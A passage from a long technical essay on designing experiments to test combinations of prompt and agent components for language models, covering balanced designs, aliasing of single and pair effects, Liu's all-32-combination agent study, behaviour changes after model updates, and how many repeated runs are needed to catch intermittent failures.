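Here *r*ᵢ is the number of prompts that contain component *i*, *λ*ᵢⱼ is the number that contain both *i* and *j*, and the bars mark the averages. A fully balanced plan scores zero. For each prompt in turn, the program tries all 36 ways of replacing one of its components with one of the 12 it lacks. It then makes the replacement that lowers the score most. When a full pass through the prompts doesn't lower the score, the program starts again from new random prompts, and at the end it keeps the best plan it found.

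The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the relative importance of unequal use of single components and uneven pairing. Xie and colleagues chose them by simulation. They first ran a small pilot, with a bare prompt and 15 prompts of one component each, to get plausible effect sizes. Then they simulated experiments in which three, four or five components mattered, and for each case picked the weights whose plan identified those components most reliably.

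The weights probably should not matter for 21 prompts. The schoolgirl plan makes both sums in the formula as small as they can be (2.4 and 25.2), so no plan scores lower, whatever the weights are. Tuning the weights can then change only where the search stops or which of several equally good plans it finds.

### Detecting a failure and estimating an effect

A tester can detect a pair that always causes a failure by testing it once. But an instruction that lowers accuracy by two points doesn't make any particular prompt fail. To detect its effect, the tester has to compare the scores of several prompts that contain it with the scores of several that don't, and each score also reflects the other instructions in its prompt.

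Xie and colleagues make the comparison by assuming that effects add up. A prompt's expected score is then the score of the bare prompt plus the effects of its three components. For example, if the bare prompt scores 83, one component adds a point, another takes away four and the third does nothing, the prompt should score 80. Any departure from the sum is an interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this definition for three kinds of demand on a model that writes code: output format, persona and urgency. If each demand costs two points alone and all three together cost ten, the interaction is −4. (That figure combines the interactions between pairs with any that needs all three demands.)

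If effects add up, the tester can predict the effect of a pair that never occurred from the effects of its two components. The 21 prompts can therefore supply estimates for all 15 components. The same plan is much worse for finding a faulty pair. If each of the 105 pairs is equally likely to be the faulty one, the plan has at least a 40 per cent chance of missing it.

Effects are easier to estimate when the design is balanced. If two components always occurred together, no analysis could separate their effects, and if a component occurred in only one prompt, the estimate of its effect would depend on a single score. If 21 prompts are chosen at random, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of the 15 components never occurs, and the 21 prompts together contain only about 48 different pairs on average.

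Because every prompt has exactly three components, the experiment can rank the components against one another but can't show whether any of them is better than adding nothing. If all 15 effects were one point higher and the bare prompt's score were three points lower, the expected score of every three-component prompt would be unchanged, so both possibilities fit the data equally well. In a plan that uses every component equally often, the estimates average zero, and a positive estimate means only that the component did better than the average component.

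### The experiment

Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. They ran each prompt on the same 200 problems at temperature 0 and recorded the percentage of correct answers. They compared nine plans: three with tuned weights, one with equal weights, four built by other rules, and one random. They left out a tenth plan because its results showed no effect for any component. They analyzed each plan's results in two ways, using one method that discards components with weak effects and another that estimates the effects of all 15.

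The same two components came out as harmful in all three tuned plans. "Algebra" is an instruction to define variables and set up equations first, and "DrawTable" is an instruction to arrange the information in a table or list. Both are established prompting techniques, so the result is useful to anyone who would have added them by default. Thinking step by step and solving the parts of a problem separately came out as helpful in two of the tuned plans.

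Some of the published figures are inconsistent with 21 prompts. Xie and colleagues report perfectly equal use of the components for four of the plans, but 63 places can't be divided equally among 15 components. For one plan they report a pair unevenness of 24, below the minimum of 25.2 for 21 prompts. They also report ten degrees of freedom left after estimating 15 effects, which would mean 25 prompts. Even 25 prompts would leave out at least 30 pairs, so the argument about coverage still holds, but the uncertainty about the number of prompts makes the comparison between plans harder to trust.

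A plan with 21 prompts and 200 problems needs 4,200 answers, and so would the Steiner triple system if each of its 35 prompts ran on 120 problems. Each component would still contribute to 840 answers on average, and every pair would occur. The tester would sample fewer problems but could average out any interactions over more prompts. Since adding a prompt takes little work apart from collecting the answers, the 35-prompt plan seems the better choice for 15 components.

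### New problems

Xie and colleagues then checked the estimates on problems the plans had not used. For each plan, they built one prompt from the three components with the highest estimates and another from the three with the lowest. They compared both with the bare prompt on 100 problems and repeated this with ten random seeds. The bare prompt got about 83 per cent right.

The harmful side held up well. For eight of the nine plans, the prompt with the lowest estimates scored between 4.2 and 7.1 points below the bare prompt. Almost every plan had put Algebra and DrawTable among its worst three. The helpful side was much weaker:

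| Plan | Components confirmed by both analyses | Change from the "best" three, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for three active components | 3 | zero or below |
| Tuned for four | 4 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Tuned for five | 0 | +1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Equal weights | 1 | −0.4 |
| Greedy construction | 0 | −2.1 |
| Random | 1 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Each of the three gains is about as large as its own error, so none of them is good evidence that the chosen components help. Xie and colleagues explain the weak gains by the high baseline, which leaves little room for improvement. That may be part of it, but a model that gets 17 per cent of the problems wrong could still gain a few points. The estimates are also relative, as explained above. If most of the 15 components do slight harm, the "best" three may be only the least harmful, and a prompt built from them would do no better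 than a bare one. A plan that included the bare prompt a few times would help settle this. The pilot did include it, but used only 50 problems per prompt, which gives each score an error of about five points.

The random plan matched the plan tuned for four components on the helpful side, and its 6.7-point loss on the harmful side was among the largest. Xie and colleagues reply that this success isn't reproducible. The random plan used some components much more than others, its least precise estimate had nearly three times the standard error of its most precise one, and only Algebra passed both analyses. They think that it ranked the components well by chance, and that a developer would have had no reason to trust the ranking before seeing the results on new problems.

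This is a fair warning about relying on one random plan, since another draw might have left out Algebra. But the same argument counts against the plan with the largest gain, the one tuned for five components, because the two analyses agreed on none of its effects. According to the paper's text, each tuned plan has three or four confirmed components, but the paper's table lists none for this one. The plan tuned for three fit its own data most closely, yet it was the only one of the nine to miss the usual result on the harmful side. Xie and colleagues still recommend tuning for as many active components as each prompt contains, as this plan does, when the tester has no better information. The experiment had only one plan of each kind, so it can't show that tuning helps, though it does show that a large effect like Algebra's is easy to find with almost any plan.

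Their simulations, which used 20 to 80 components, are a better test of the scoring rule because they repeated each setting 30 times. No rule was best on every measure, but the balance score with equal weights was consistently among the good ones, so it is a sensible choice when no block design is available.

### Single effects mixed with pair effects

Xie and colleagues cite evidence that prompt components can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another, but their analysis has no term for these interactions. Suppose that two components lower a prompt's score by eight points when they appear together, but neither lowers it alone. If the pair appears in one prompt, and each of that prompt's three components appears in four prompts in total, all three components' average scores fall by two points, even though the third has no part in the interaction. That drop is larger than any of the gains in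 the table.

The Fano plane shows the problem exactly. Take the seven tests for the assistant's tools and the eighth test with every tool on, and suppose that the score is 80 except when the calculator and the file reader are on together, which costs eight points:

| Tests | Web search | Calculator | File reader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | on | on | on | 72 |
| 5 and 7 | on | off | off | 80 |
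| 2 and 6 | off | on | off | 80 |
| 3 and 4 | off | off | on | 80 |

Web search has no effect on the score, yet the four tests with it average 76 and the four without it average 80. This happens because the score drops from 80 to 72 when the calculator and the file reader are both on, and web search is on in exactly those tests where the other two tools are both on or both off. The calculator and the file reader also each appear to lower the score by four points. An additive model that starts at 84 and subtracts four points for each tool that is on fits all eight results perfectly. A ninth test with every tool off would distinguish the two explanations, because the score would be 80 if only the combination of calculator and file reader matters and 84 if the additive model is correct.

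Web search has the same relation to two other pairs, the calendar with email and the memory with the code runner. Each of these pairs shares a test with web search in the Fano plan. Every other tool also has three such pairs. Leaving out the eighth test doesn't help, because the pattern already holds in the first seven. Statisticians say that each tool's single effect is *aliased* with the effects of its three pairs.

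The plan is standard in industry, where experimenters usually build it from a formula. TIBCO's *How to Read the Aliases of Main Effects & Interactions Spreadsheet* starts with all eight combinations of three factors, coded +1 for on and −1 for off. Multiplying their columns gives four more factors: 4 = 1 × 2, 5 = 1 × 3, 6 = 2 × 3, and 7 = 1 × 2 × 3. Factor 1 is then aliased with the pairs 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 6 and 7. Grouping each factor with each of its aliased pairs gives seven distinct triples, which form a Fano plane.

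Box and Hunter (1961) show that such a plan uses all *N* tests to estimate each effect, which gives each estimate a variance of 4*σ*²/*N*, where *σ*² is the variance of one score. With eight tests this is *σ*²/2. If the eight tests were instead a bare prompt and seven prompts with one tool each, each effect would be estimated from just two scores, with variance 2*σ*², four times as large. But those estimates would measure each tool's effect on its own, without interactions, whereas the balanced plan is accurate only if the interactions are small.

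According to lecture notes from the University of South Carolina, the only solution for a plan of this kind is a model that assumes the interactions are unimportant. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, compares testing seven factors in eight runs to kicking a computer. It may start working, but you won't learn what was wrong.

### Paying for separate estimates

The tester can remove the confusion by adding the reverse of each of the eight tests, with every tool that was on switched off and every tool that was off switched on. The resulting 16 tests form an orthogonal array of strength 3. The calculator and the file reader are now on together in four tests, two with web search and two without, so the estimate for web search is correctly zero. However, some of the new tests switch on four tools, which the three-at-a-time limit doesn't allow.

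Statisticians call the same property *resolution*, which for these plans is one more than the strength. According to JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, resolution III leaves single effects aliased with pairs. Resolution IV separates single effects from pairs but may leave pairs aliased with one another. Resolution V also separates pairs from one another but may leave them aliased with three-way interactions.

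Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, recommend strength 3 when the tester cares about single effects and wants to protect them against interactions. This takes 16 tests instead of 128 for seven on/off factors. Yu, Zhao and Zhu acknowledge that the plan doesn't identify the interactions themselves.

Yu and colleagues' example used all 16 combinations of four factors, with eight answers to each prompt from DeepSeek's v4-pro model. The task was a proof in statistics, marked out of six, with one point deducted per 1,000 tokens. The two factors of interest were whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem and whether the prompt included formulas. They estimated coefficients of −0.055 and 0.283 and concluded that the effects were too small to matter because together they fell below a threshold of 0.5. But they coded the two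 values of each factor as −1 and +1, so including formulas raised the adjusted score by about 0.57 points, twice the coefficient, which may matter in some applications.

A tester who wants to estimate the pair effects themselves needs at least as many tests as there are unknowns. Seven on/off factors have an average, seven single effects and 21 pair effects, so the minimum is 29 tests. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses the minimum number of configurations for five on/off choices in the training of small language models. The average, five single effects and ten pair effects make 16 unknowns, and the study trained models in 16 of the 32 possible configurations, twice each with different random seeds. Its estimates separate single effects from pair effects, but they are reliable only if interactions among three or more choices are small.

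If every prompt contains exactly three of the 15 components, the minimum is 105 prompts. Each component belongs to two of the three pairs in its prompt, so the tester can divide the component's own effect between those pairs and describe every score by pair effects alone. The 15 components form 105 pairs, so there are 105 effects to estimate. The minimum is three times the number of prompts in the Steiner triple system and five times the budget of Xie and colleagues. At 200 problems per prompt, 105 prompts require 21,000 answers.

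*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) scores every subset of the components, so it needs no test plan, and then estimates single effects, pair effects and larger interactions together. This takes 32 prompts for five components but would take 32,768 for 15.

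## Five agent components tested in all 32 combinations

An experiment that tries every combination of five components also shows what a shorter plan would have missed. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran one on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. The components are five blocks of text in the system prompt, each a few hundred characters long:

- *planning* tells the model to plan its search for information before each action
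- *tools* explains how to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer
- *memory* tells the model to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information
- *structured reasoning* asks it to set out the evidence, the gaps and the next step
- *reflection* asks it to judge after each result whether it is getting closer

In the main experiment, Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one source. The F₁ score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 1. Liu also ran the 32 combinations on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and on HotpotQA with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and tested a selection of them with two small Qwen2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. All the models except Haiku date from 2024.

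Nearly all of these scores come from a single random seed, but Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds on the 8B model. In those runs, an agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and an agent with all five components averaged 0.177 (*p* = 0.023). On GSM8K, the best agent had tools, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43 per cent of the problems, compared with 24 per cent for all five components and 22 per cent for tools alone.

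Liu stresses that, on every model and task, some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the highest of many noisy scores will usually exceed any one other score even if the components make no difference. The ten-seed comparison is much better evidence, but it covers only one model and one task. *Harness^2* (2026) provides a counterexample on a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Improving an agent's prompts, skills and scripts raised its score from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the prompt-related parts then lowered the score to 79.3, and removing the skills lowered it to 75.5. Those parts had been refined together for that agent, whereas Liu wrote each component separately.

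### Replaying a six-test plan

Suppose a tester could afford only six of the 32 combinations. The earlier plan for five conditions in a circle, with three neighbours on in every test but the first, gives these six:

| Components on | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.049 | 0.085 |
| planning, tools, reflection | 0.160 | 0.404 |
| planning, tools, memory | 0.178 | 0.347 |
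| tools, memory, reasoning | 0.183 | 0.400 |
| memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.044 | 0.118 |

The tests cover all four on/off cases for every pair of components, 40 cases in all. For example, planning and tools are both on in the third and fourth tests. Only planning is on in the second, only tools are on in the fifth, and both are off in the first and last.

On the 8B model, the plan clearly shows that tools matter. The three tests with tools score at least 0.160, and the three without score at most 0.049. But ten of the 26 untested combinations beat the plan's best score of 0.183, including tools alone (0.284), tools with reasoning and reflection (0.271), and the full set (0.210). The plan tests tools with each of the other four components absent, as pairwise coverage requires, but it never tests tools with all four absent at once.

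The tester could try to predict the missing scores by assuming that effects add up. Six scores are just enough to work out a starting level and five separate effects, with nothing left over to check the assumption. On the 8B scores, tools add 0.123, reasoning 0.012, planning 0.007 and memory 0.002, while reflection subtracts 0.016. The tester would therefore choose everything except reflection:

| Components on | Predicted from the six tests | Score in the full table | Ten-seed average |
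|---|---|---|---|
| tools | 0.170 | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.165 | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| planning, tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.172 | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| planning, tools, memory, reasoning | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| all five | 0.173 | 0.210 | 0.177 |

The agent the plan recommends has three unnecessary components and scores 0.181 averaged over ten seeds, compared with 0.233 for the tools alone.

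The same table also shows that scores from the full factorial can be unreliable. Planning, tools, reasoning and reflection together had the third-best score of all 32 combinations, but the lowest ten-seed average of the 11 combinations that Liu lists. The prediction from six tests was much closer to that average than the full-factorial score was. Tools with memory rose from twelfth in the full factorial to second among the 11. None of the six planned tests is on the ten-seed list, so we can't tell how the plan would have done with better measurements.

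The plan failed partly because of bad luck. If the tester swaps on and off for the tools in every test, the coverage stays the same, but the first test now has only the tools switched on, and the plan includes the best combination in the table.

There is a less accidental remedy. Liu points out that the instruction for submitting an answer is part of the tools block, so an agent without tools has never been told how to hand in its work. Half of the 32 combinations have this defect, as do half of the six tests. A tester who noticed this beforehand would keep the tools on and vary only the other four components, which takes five tests:

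| Components added to the tools | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.213 | 0.405 |
| planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.434 |
| planning, memory, reflection | 0.142 | 0.383 |
| planning, memory, reasoning | 0.210 | 0.429 |

This plan includes the best combination for the 8B model and comes within 0.007 of the best for the 70B model. Adding up effects would still mislead the tester on the 8B model, because the predicted winner is tools with reasoning, which scores only 0.217. Testers should therefore test any predicted winner directly before adopting it.

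*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) includes such a step. The study gave a coding agent four optional aids for writing a simulator's input files and tested eight of the 16 combinations, chosen to keep the effects of single aids separate from the effects of pairs. It then added a ninth combination, which it describes as the predicted best. The ninth scored 0.911 and the best of the eight scored 0.921, a difference within the variation between runs. By the study's own estimates, one of the three aids in the ninth combination was slightly harmful, so the predicted best should have been the other two aids alone. That combination was already in the plan and had the top score, so the extra test gave no reason to change the choice.

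### Separate effects or interactions

Liu compared two statistical models of the 8B model's 32 scores, one with a separate effect for each component and one that also includes a term for each of the ten pairs. Liu fitted each to 31 of the scores, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every score. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than using the average, the model without pair terms reached 0.872 and the model with them reached 0.748. Liu concludes that the interference between components is mostly additive and that developers can assess each component on its own.

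The tools account for almost all of that success. A model whose only input is whether the tools are on reaches 0.842. Among the 16 combinations with tools, the other four separate effects explain 37 per cent of the variation, and in the same leave-one-out test they predict worse than the plain average. Liu contrasts the good fit with *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, where separate effects explained 72 and 77 per cent of the variation in two models. Liu suggests that agent components behave more systematically than ordinary parts of a prompt. A simpler explanation seems to be that the tools determine whether the agent is able to answer at all.

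The pair model's lower score also doesn't show that pairs don't interact. The model has to estimate 16 numbers from 31 noisy scores, so it would predict badly even if a few of the interactions were real. Scores for the 16 combinations with tools have a standard deviation of 0.040. A single combination varies by about as much from one seed to the next, between 0.027 and 0.049 for those that Liu repeated, so a table from one seed can show very little beyond the effect of the tools.

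However, Liu finds that a component's effect often changes sign depending on which other components are present. The analysis compares what a component adds to the score of a smaller set with what it adds to the score of a larger set containing the smaller one. In 18 of the 20 cases where the effect increases most from the smaller set to the larger, the component lowers the smaller set's score and raises the larger set's. But none of the 20 is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Structured reasoning and reflection also have average effects close to zero, so two estimates of either component's effect that are far apart will usually have opposite signs.

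Reflection shows how much depends on the number of seeds. The table gives the change in score when it joins each set of components that includes the tools:

| Already on, besides tools | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| memory | +0.024 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| planning | −0.044 | | +0.005 |
| planning, memory | −0.036 | | +0.036 |
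| reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| memory, reasoning | +0.030 | | +0.005 |
| planning, reasoning | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| planning, memory, reasoning | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

The ten-seed figures suggest a modest interaction between two components: reflection lowers the score by three or four points out of 100 when the agent has no structured reasoning and makes almost no difference when it does. In the first column, reflection seems to change from harmful to helpful, with a gain of 0.107 when the agent has planning and reasoning, but that gain becomes a small loss with ten seeds.

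In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a larger change of sign in a different kind of system, where one language model rewrites the prompts and tools of another. When the first model could not try out its changes before submitting them, letting it also revise its own instructions lowered the final success rate on programming tasks from 39.2 to 31.8 per cent. When it could try them out, letting it revise its own instructions raised the rate from 39.8 to 41.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues made only one optimisation run under each of the four conditions. In the run that scored 31.8 per cent, no revised agent did better than the starting agent on the validation tasks, so that figure is just a new measurement of the starting agent. Still, the interaction has an obvious explanation, since a model that cannot check its conclusions may write wrong ones into its own instructions.

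### An effect that needs three components

The largest interaction in Liu's data involves tools, structured reasoning and reflection. The agent with tools alone scores 0.284. Adding only reasoning lowers the score to 0.217, and adding only reflection lowers it to 0.212. If the two losses added up, the agent with both would score 0.145, but it scores 0.271, which is 0.126 more. Without tools, the agent with both reasoning and reflection scores 0.048 less than their separate effects predict. The three-way effect is the difference between these two results, 0.126 − (−0.048) = 0.174, or 0.175 in Liu's unrounded figures.

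Liu rightly presents the three-way effect as an exploratory finding. Its 95 per cent interval, from 0.004 to 0.352, barely excludes zero, and is less convincing because Liu singled out this effect as the largest in the data. More than a quarter of the effect comes from agents that had no instructions for submitting an answer. For agents that had them, the surplus falls from 0.126 to 0.045 in the ten-seed averages. The smaller figure is about twice its standard error if the four averages involved are independent. On GSM8K the three-way effect is close to zero.

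A pairwise plan could not have measured this three-way interaction. The calculation needs all eight on/off combinations of the three components, and the plan's six tests include only five. They omit reasoning alone, reflection alone and, most importantly, all three components together. If the effect is real, it also shows how a pairwise plan can lead a developer to reject a good design. Reasoning and reflection each appear to hurt performance when added to the tools, so a developer who has seen only those results has no reason to try adding both.

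Interactions among several factors may also depend on the prompt's wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured how subtle changes to a prompt template affect which interactions between parts of the input a model responds to. Interactions involving few parts were the most stable, and those involving many were the least stable. A tester who finds a three-way effect with one wording should therefore confirm it with another before relying on it.

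Liu's scores contradict the paper's claim about searching step by step. Liu says that a developer who starts with tools on GSM8K and adds one component at a time would stop immediately, because every addition makes the agent worse. But in the paper's table, the score rises from 22 per cent with tools alone to 33 per cent with tools and reflection. Adding structured reasoning then raises it to 43 per cent, the best result of all. On HotpotQA, the same procedure also ends at the top score for both Llama models. The scores contain a lot of noise, but they include no case where interactions mislead a step-by-step search.

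Another control experiment has a similar problem. Adding components makes the prompt longer, and length alone might do harm. Liu compared prompts containing two or four real components with prompts of the same length filled with meaningless text. The meaningless prompts scored only 0.031 and 0.024, the same as agents without tools, so the padding had apparently replaced the tools block too. To test the effect of length, the tester would have to keep the tools and add the padding to them. The three-at-a-time limit makes sense if the components themselves distract the model, but if the extra words do, a limit on prompt length would make more sense.

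### The same components on another model

The third column of the reflection table shows that the 70B model responds differently. Adding reflection to the tools lowers the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raises the 70B model's by the same amount. The loss at 8B also appears in the ten-seed averages, but the gain at 70B was measured with only one seed. Seven of the eight comparisons at 70B favour reflection, so a real benefit is plausible.

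The six-test plan does much better on the 70B model, too. Its scores imply that tools add 0.319, reflection adds 0.037, reasoning makes no difference, and planning and memory lower the score. The predicted best combinations are tools and reflection, with or without reasoning, and these two do share the highest score, 0.441. Part of this must be luck, given the noise in a single seed. Even so, a tester using the same six tests would drop reflection from one model and keep it for the other.

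On Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu tried eight combinations with one seed and found almost no difference between them. Tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398. (The paper gives a range of 0.395 to 0.398 for all eight, but it also reports that adding memory to one combination lowered its score by 5 per cent, and both can't be right.) Liu attributes the small differences to unnecessary components harming more capable models less. But a score of 0.40 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so something else may have limited every combination's score, such as the maximum of four steps per question.

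Tests of newer models suggest that such differences do not fade as models become more capable. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three ways of organising an agent on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using questions that require web browsing and file reading. One was a simple loop of thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a complete plan before acting. The largest gap was for Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, which answered 56 per cent of the harder questions correctly with the simple loop and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. This contradicted Starace's prediction, registered in advance, that the choice would matter less for stronger models. GPT-5.5 gained less than two points from the same change.

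The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault at the provider. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so the gap doesn't measure organisation alone. But the effects differed significantly between models however Starace treated the faulty runs, so the study's advice against generalising such findings from one model family to another seems sound.

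Even the amount of structure in a prompt can affect models differently. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models the same 24 tasks with light, moderate and strict instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 23 tasks with the light version and 16 with the strict one, and all eight of its failures under the strict version were answers in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict version, completing 22 tasks against 21 with the light one. A difference of one task in a single run is no evidence that strictness helps Qwen, but the contrast with Gemini's loss of seven is less likely to be due to chance.

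### After a model update

Developers meet the same problem when a provider replaces a model with its successor. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes systems that get better or worse after a new model version, with no change to the code or prompts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so the developers added a step that cleared the text and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished early, which made the step unnecessary. A newer model can also make a component more useful. When agents summarised their earlier work to save space, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent on a web-search test however much room it got, while Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent with the same set-up.

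Some components remain useful for only part of the work. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes a second agent that checks the first one's output. With Opus 4.5, the checking agent caught significant problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, it still helped with the hardest parts but was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, so a test set of easy tasks would have suggested removing it. The developer first cut many components at once to simplify the system, but could not match the original performance and found it hard to tell which components had mattered, so removing one at a time worked better.

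After a model update, a tester can reuse the plan but not its results. The plan still covers every pair, because coverage depends only on the factors and values. But the results describe the old model, including which components help, which pairs cause trouble and which effects can be ignored. With 100 questions per test, rerunning the six-test plan takes 600 answers, compared with 3,200 for all 32 combinations. The tester should also test the combination currently in use, which may not be among the six, and the same combination with each component removed in turn. For an agent with tools and reflection, that means three more tests.

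A single run of each test will reveal only large changes. On the 8B model, two single-seed scores can easily differ by 0.06 by chance, while reflection lowers the score of an agent with tools by only 0.04. Ten seeds reduce that chance difference to about 0.02. Running nine tests with ten seeds takes 9,000 answers, nearly three times as many as Liu's complete table of 32 combinations, but those answers would be more useful for deciding whether to keep reflection after an update.

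## Personas, prompt wording and answers that vary from run to run

Pairwise coverage guarantees a failed test only for pairs that cause a failure every time. Failures in ordinary software are often this consistent. JMP's *Covering Array* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, describes covering arrays as a tool for deterministic systems. An earlier JMP guide, *Overview of Covering Arrays*, calls repeated runs wasteful because they give identical results. A language model can answer differently each time, so a pair that sometimes causes a failure may pass its only test.

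### Failures that happen only sometimes

Suppose that a pair, such as the expert with web search, causes a failure in 10 per cent of the runs that include it. A single run will miss the problem nine times in ten. More generally, if the pair causes a failure with probability *f*, independently in each run, then *m* runs all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

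*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

runs that include the pair, or roughly 3/*f* when *f* is small.

| How often the pair causes a failure | Chance that one run misses it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't stop answers from varying between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites experiments at temperature 0 in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

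A model with a 10 per cent failure rate might fail on any question one time in ten, or it might always fail on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. In the first case, 29 runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, whether they repeat one question or use 29 different ones. In the second case, 29 different questions still have a 95 per cent chance, but repeating one question has only a 10 per cent chance. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should therefore add questions before adding repeats.

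Random failures also make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. In the Fano plan, one passing test cleared every pair of tools in that test. If a faulty pair fails only one run in ten, a pair must pass 29 runs to be cleared with the same 95 per cent confidence, so checking the three suspect pairs from one failed test could take 87 runs.

A single failure is weak evidence too, because models make some mistakes under any conditions. Suppose the tester runs the nine-test plan nine times, for 81 runs in all. With a background failure rate of 2 per cent, there is an 81 per cent chance of at least one failure even if no pair is bad. If the tester flags every pair with two or more failures, a bad pair that fails 12 per cent of the time has only a 30 per cent chance of being flagged, and background failures alone will flag an average of 0.7 of the 54 pairs. The first round can therefore only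 identify pairs that need further runs.

### Spending the same 81 runs differently

Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, so running nine tests nine times takes as many runs as trying every combination once. Either way, each pair of values occurs in nine runs, and a pair that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. But the nine tests include only 36 of the 108 value triples, while the full factorial includes each triple three times. A third option is to take the 27-test plan, which covers all triples, and run it three times.

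The table gives the chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10 per cent of the time when the right values are present, averaged over all combinations of each size:

| Plan | Failure needs two values | Three values | Four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tests, nine runs each | 61% | 20% | 7% |
| 27 tests, three runs each | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| 81 tests, one run each | 61% | 27% | 10% |

The full factorial is never worse on average than the nine tests, because the first run of a new combination adds more to the chance of detection than another run of an old one. It catches every three-value failure that always happens, while the nine tests catch a third of them. The advantage nearly disappears for failures that happen 1 per cent of the time, where the full factorial catches 3.0 per cent of three-value failures and the nine tests catch 2.9 per cent.

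Spreading out the runs also helps when a pair's failure rate depends on the other factors. The expert persona with web search can appear with nine combinations of template and temperature. Suppose the pair fails 90 per cent of the time with one combination and never with the others, which again averages 10 per cent. The nine-test plan tries the pair with only one combination, so it has about an 11 per cent chance of finding the problem, however often the tester repeats that test. The full factorial tries all nine once, so it has a 90 per cent chance.

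The earlier budgets gave every test 250 answers, so a longer plan needed more answers. A tester can instead divide the 2,250 answers of the nine-test plan among all 81 combinations, with about 28 answers each. Each pair still gets 250 answers. If the only constraint is the total number of answers, there is little reason to restrict the plan to nine combinations.

Repeating tests is worthwhile when combinations are expensive to set up. If preparing each one costs as much as 20 runs, trying all 81 once costs as much as 1,701 runs. For the same money, the tester could prepare the nine tests and run each one 169 times. Repetition is also necessary to measure the failure rate of a particular combination, such as the one customers will use, or to find out whether a failure was a fluke.

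Measuring an interaction also takes many answers per combination. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems under 16 combinations of prompt, reasoning mode and temperature, with one response per problem in each combination. With reasoning on, the model solved 23 problems with the plain prompt at each of the two middle temperatures, and 21 and 20 with a prompt asking for step-by-step work. At the highest temperature, it solved 20 with the plain prompt and 23 with the step-by-step prompt. Salah and Muneer conclude that developers should choose temperature and prompt together.

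Differences of two or three problems can't support that conclusion. Even if only ten of the 39 problems were toss-ups for the model, the gap between two prompts would typically vary by about two problems by chance. The study also reports that the benefit of reasoning grows from six-fold at temperature 0 to 14.3-fold at temperature 1. The ratio rose because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from seven to three out of 78, while the number with reasoning hardly changed, from 42 to 43.

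### Forty-one personas

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) ran a much larger full factorial. Their personas are roles for the model to adopt, such as "a lawyer" or "an old person", not simulated users like the novice and the expert. They combined 41 personas (including a no-persona control) with four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. Each model therefore went through 1,968 evaluations of about 5,000 multiple-choice questions each, giving nearly ten million answers. A pairwise plan for the same four factors would need 164 evaluations, a twelfth as many.

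The table compares results across the 48 settings for the same persona, averaged over personas. All five models date from 2024.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average gap between two settings, in points | Questions right in all settings, as a share of those right in any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 3.7 | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 3.0 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 6.6 | 1.4% |
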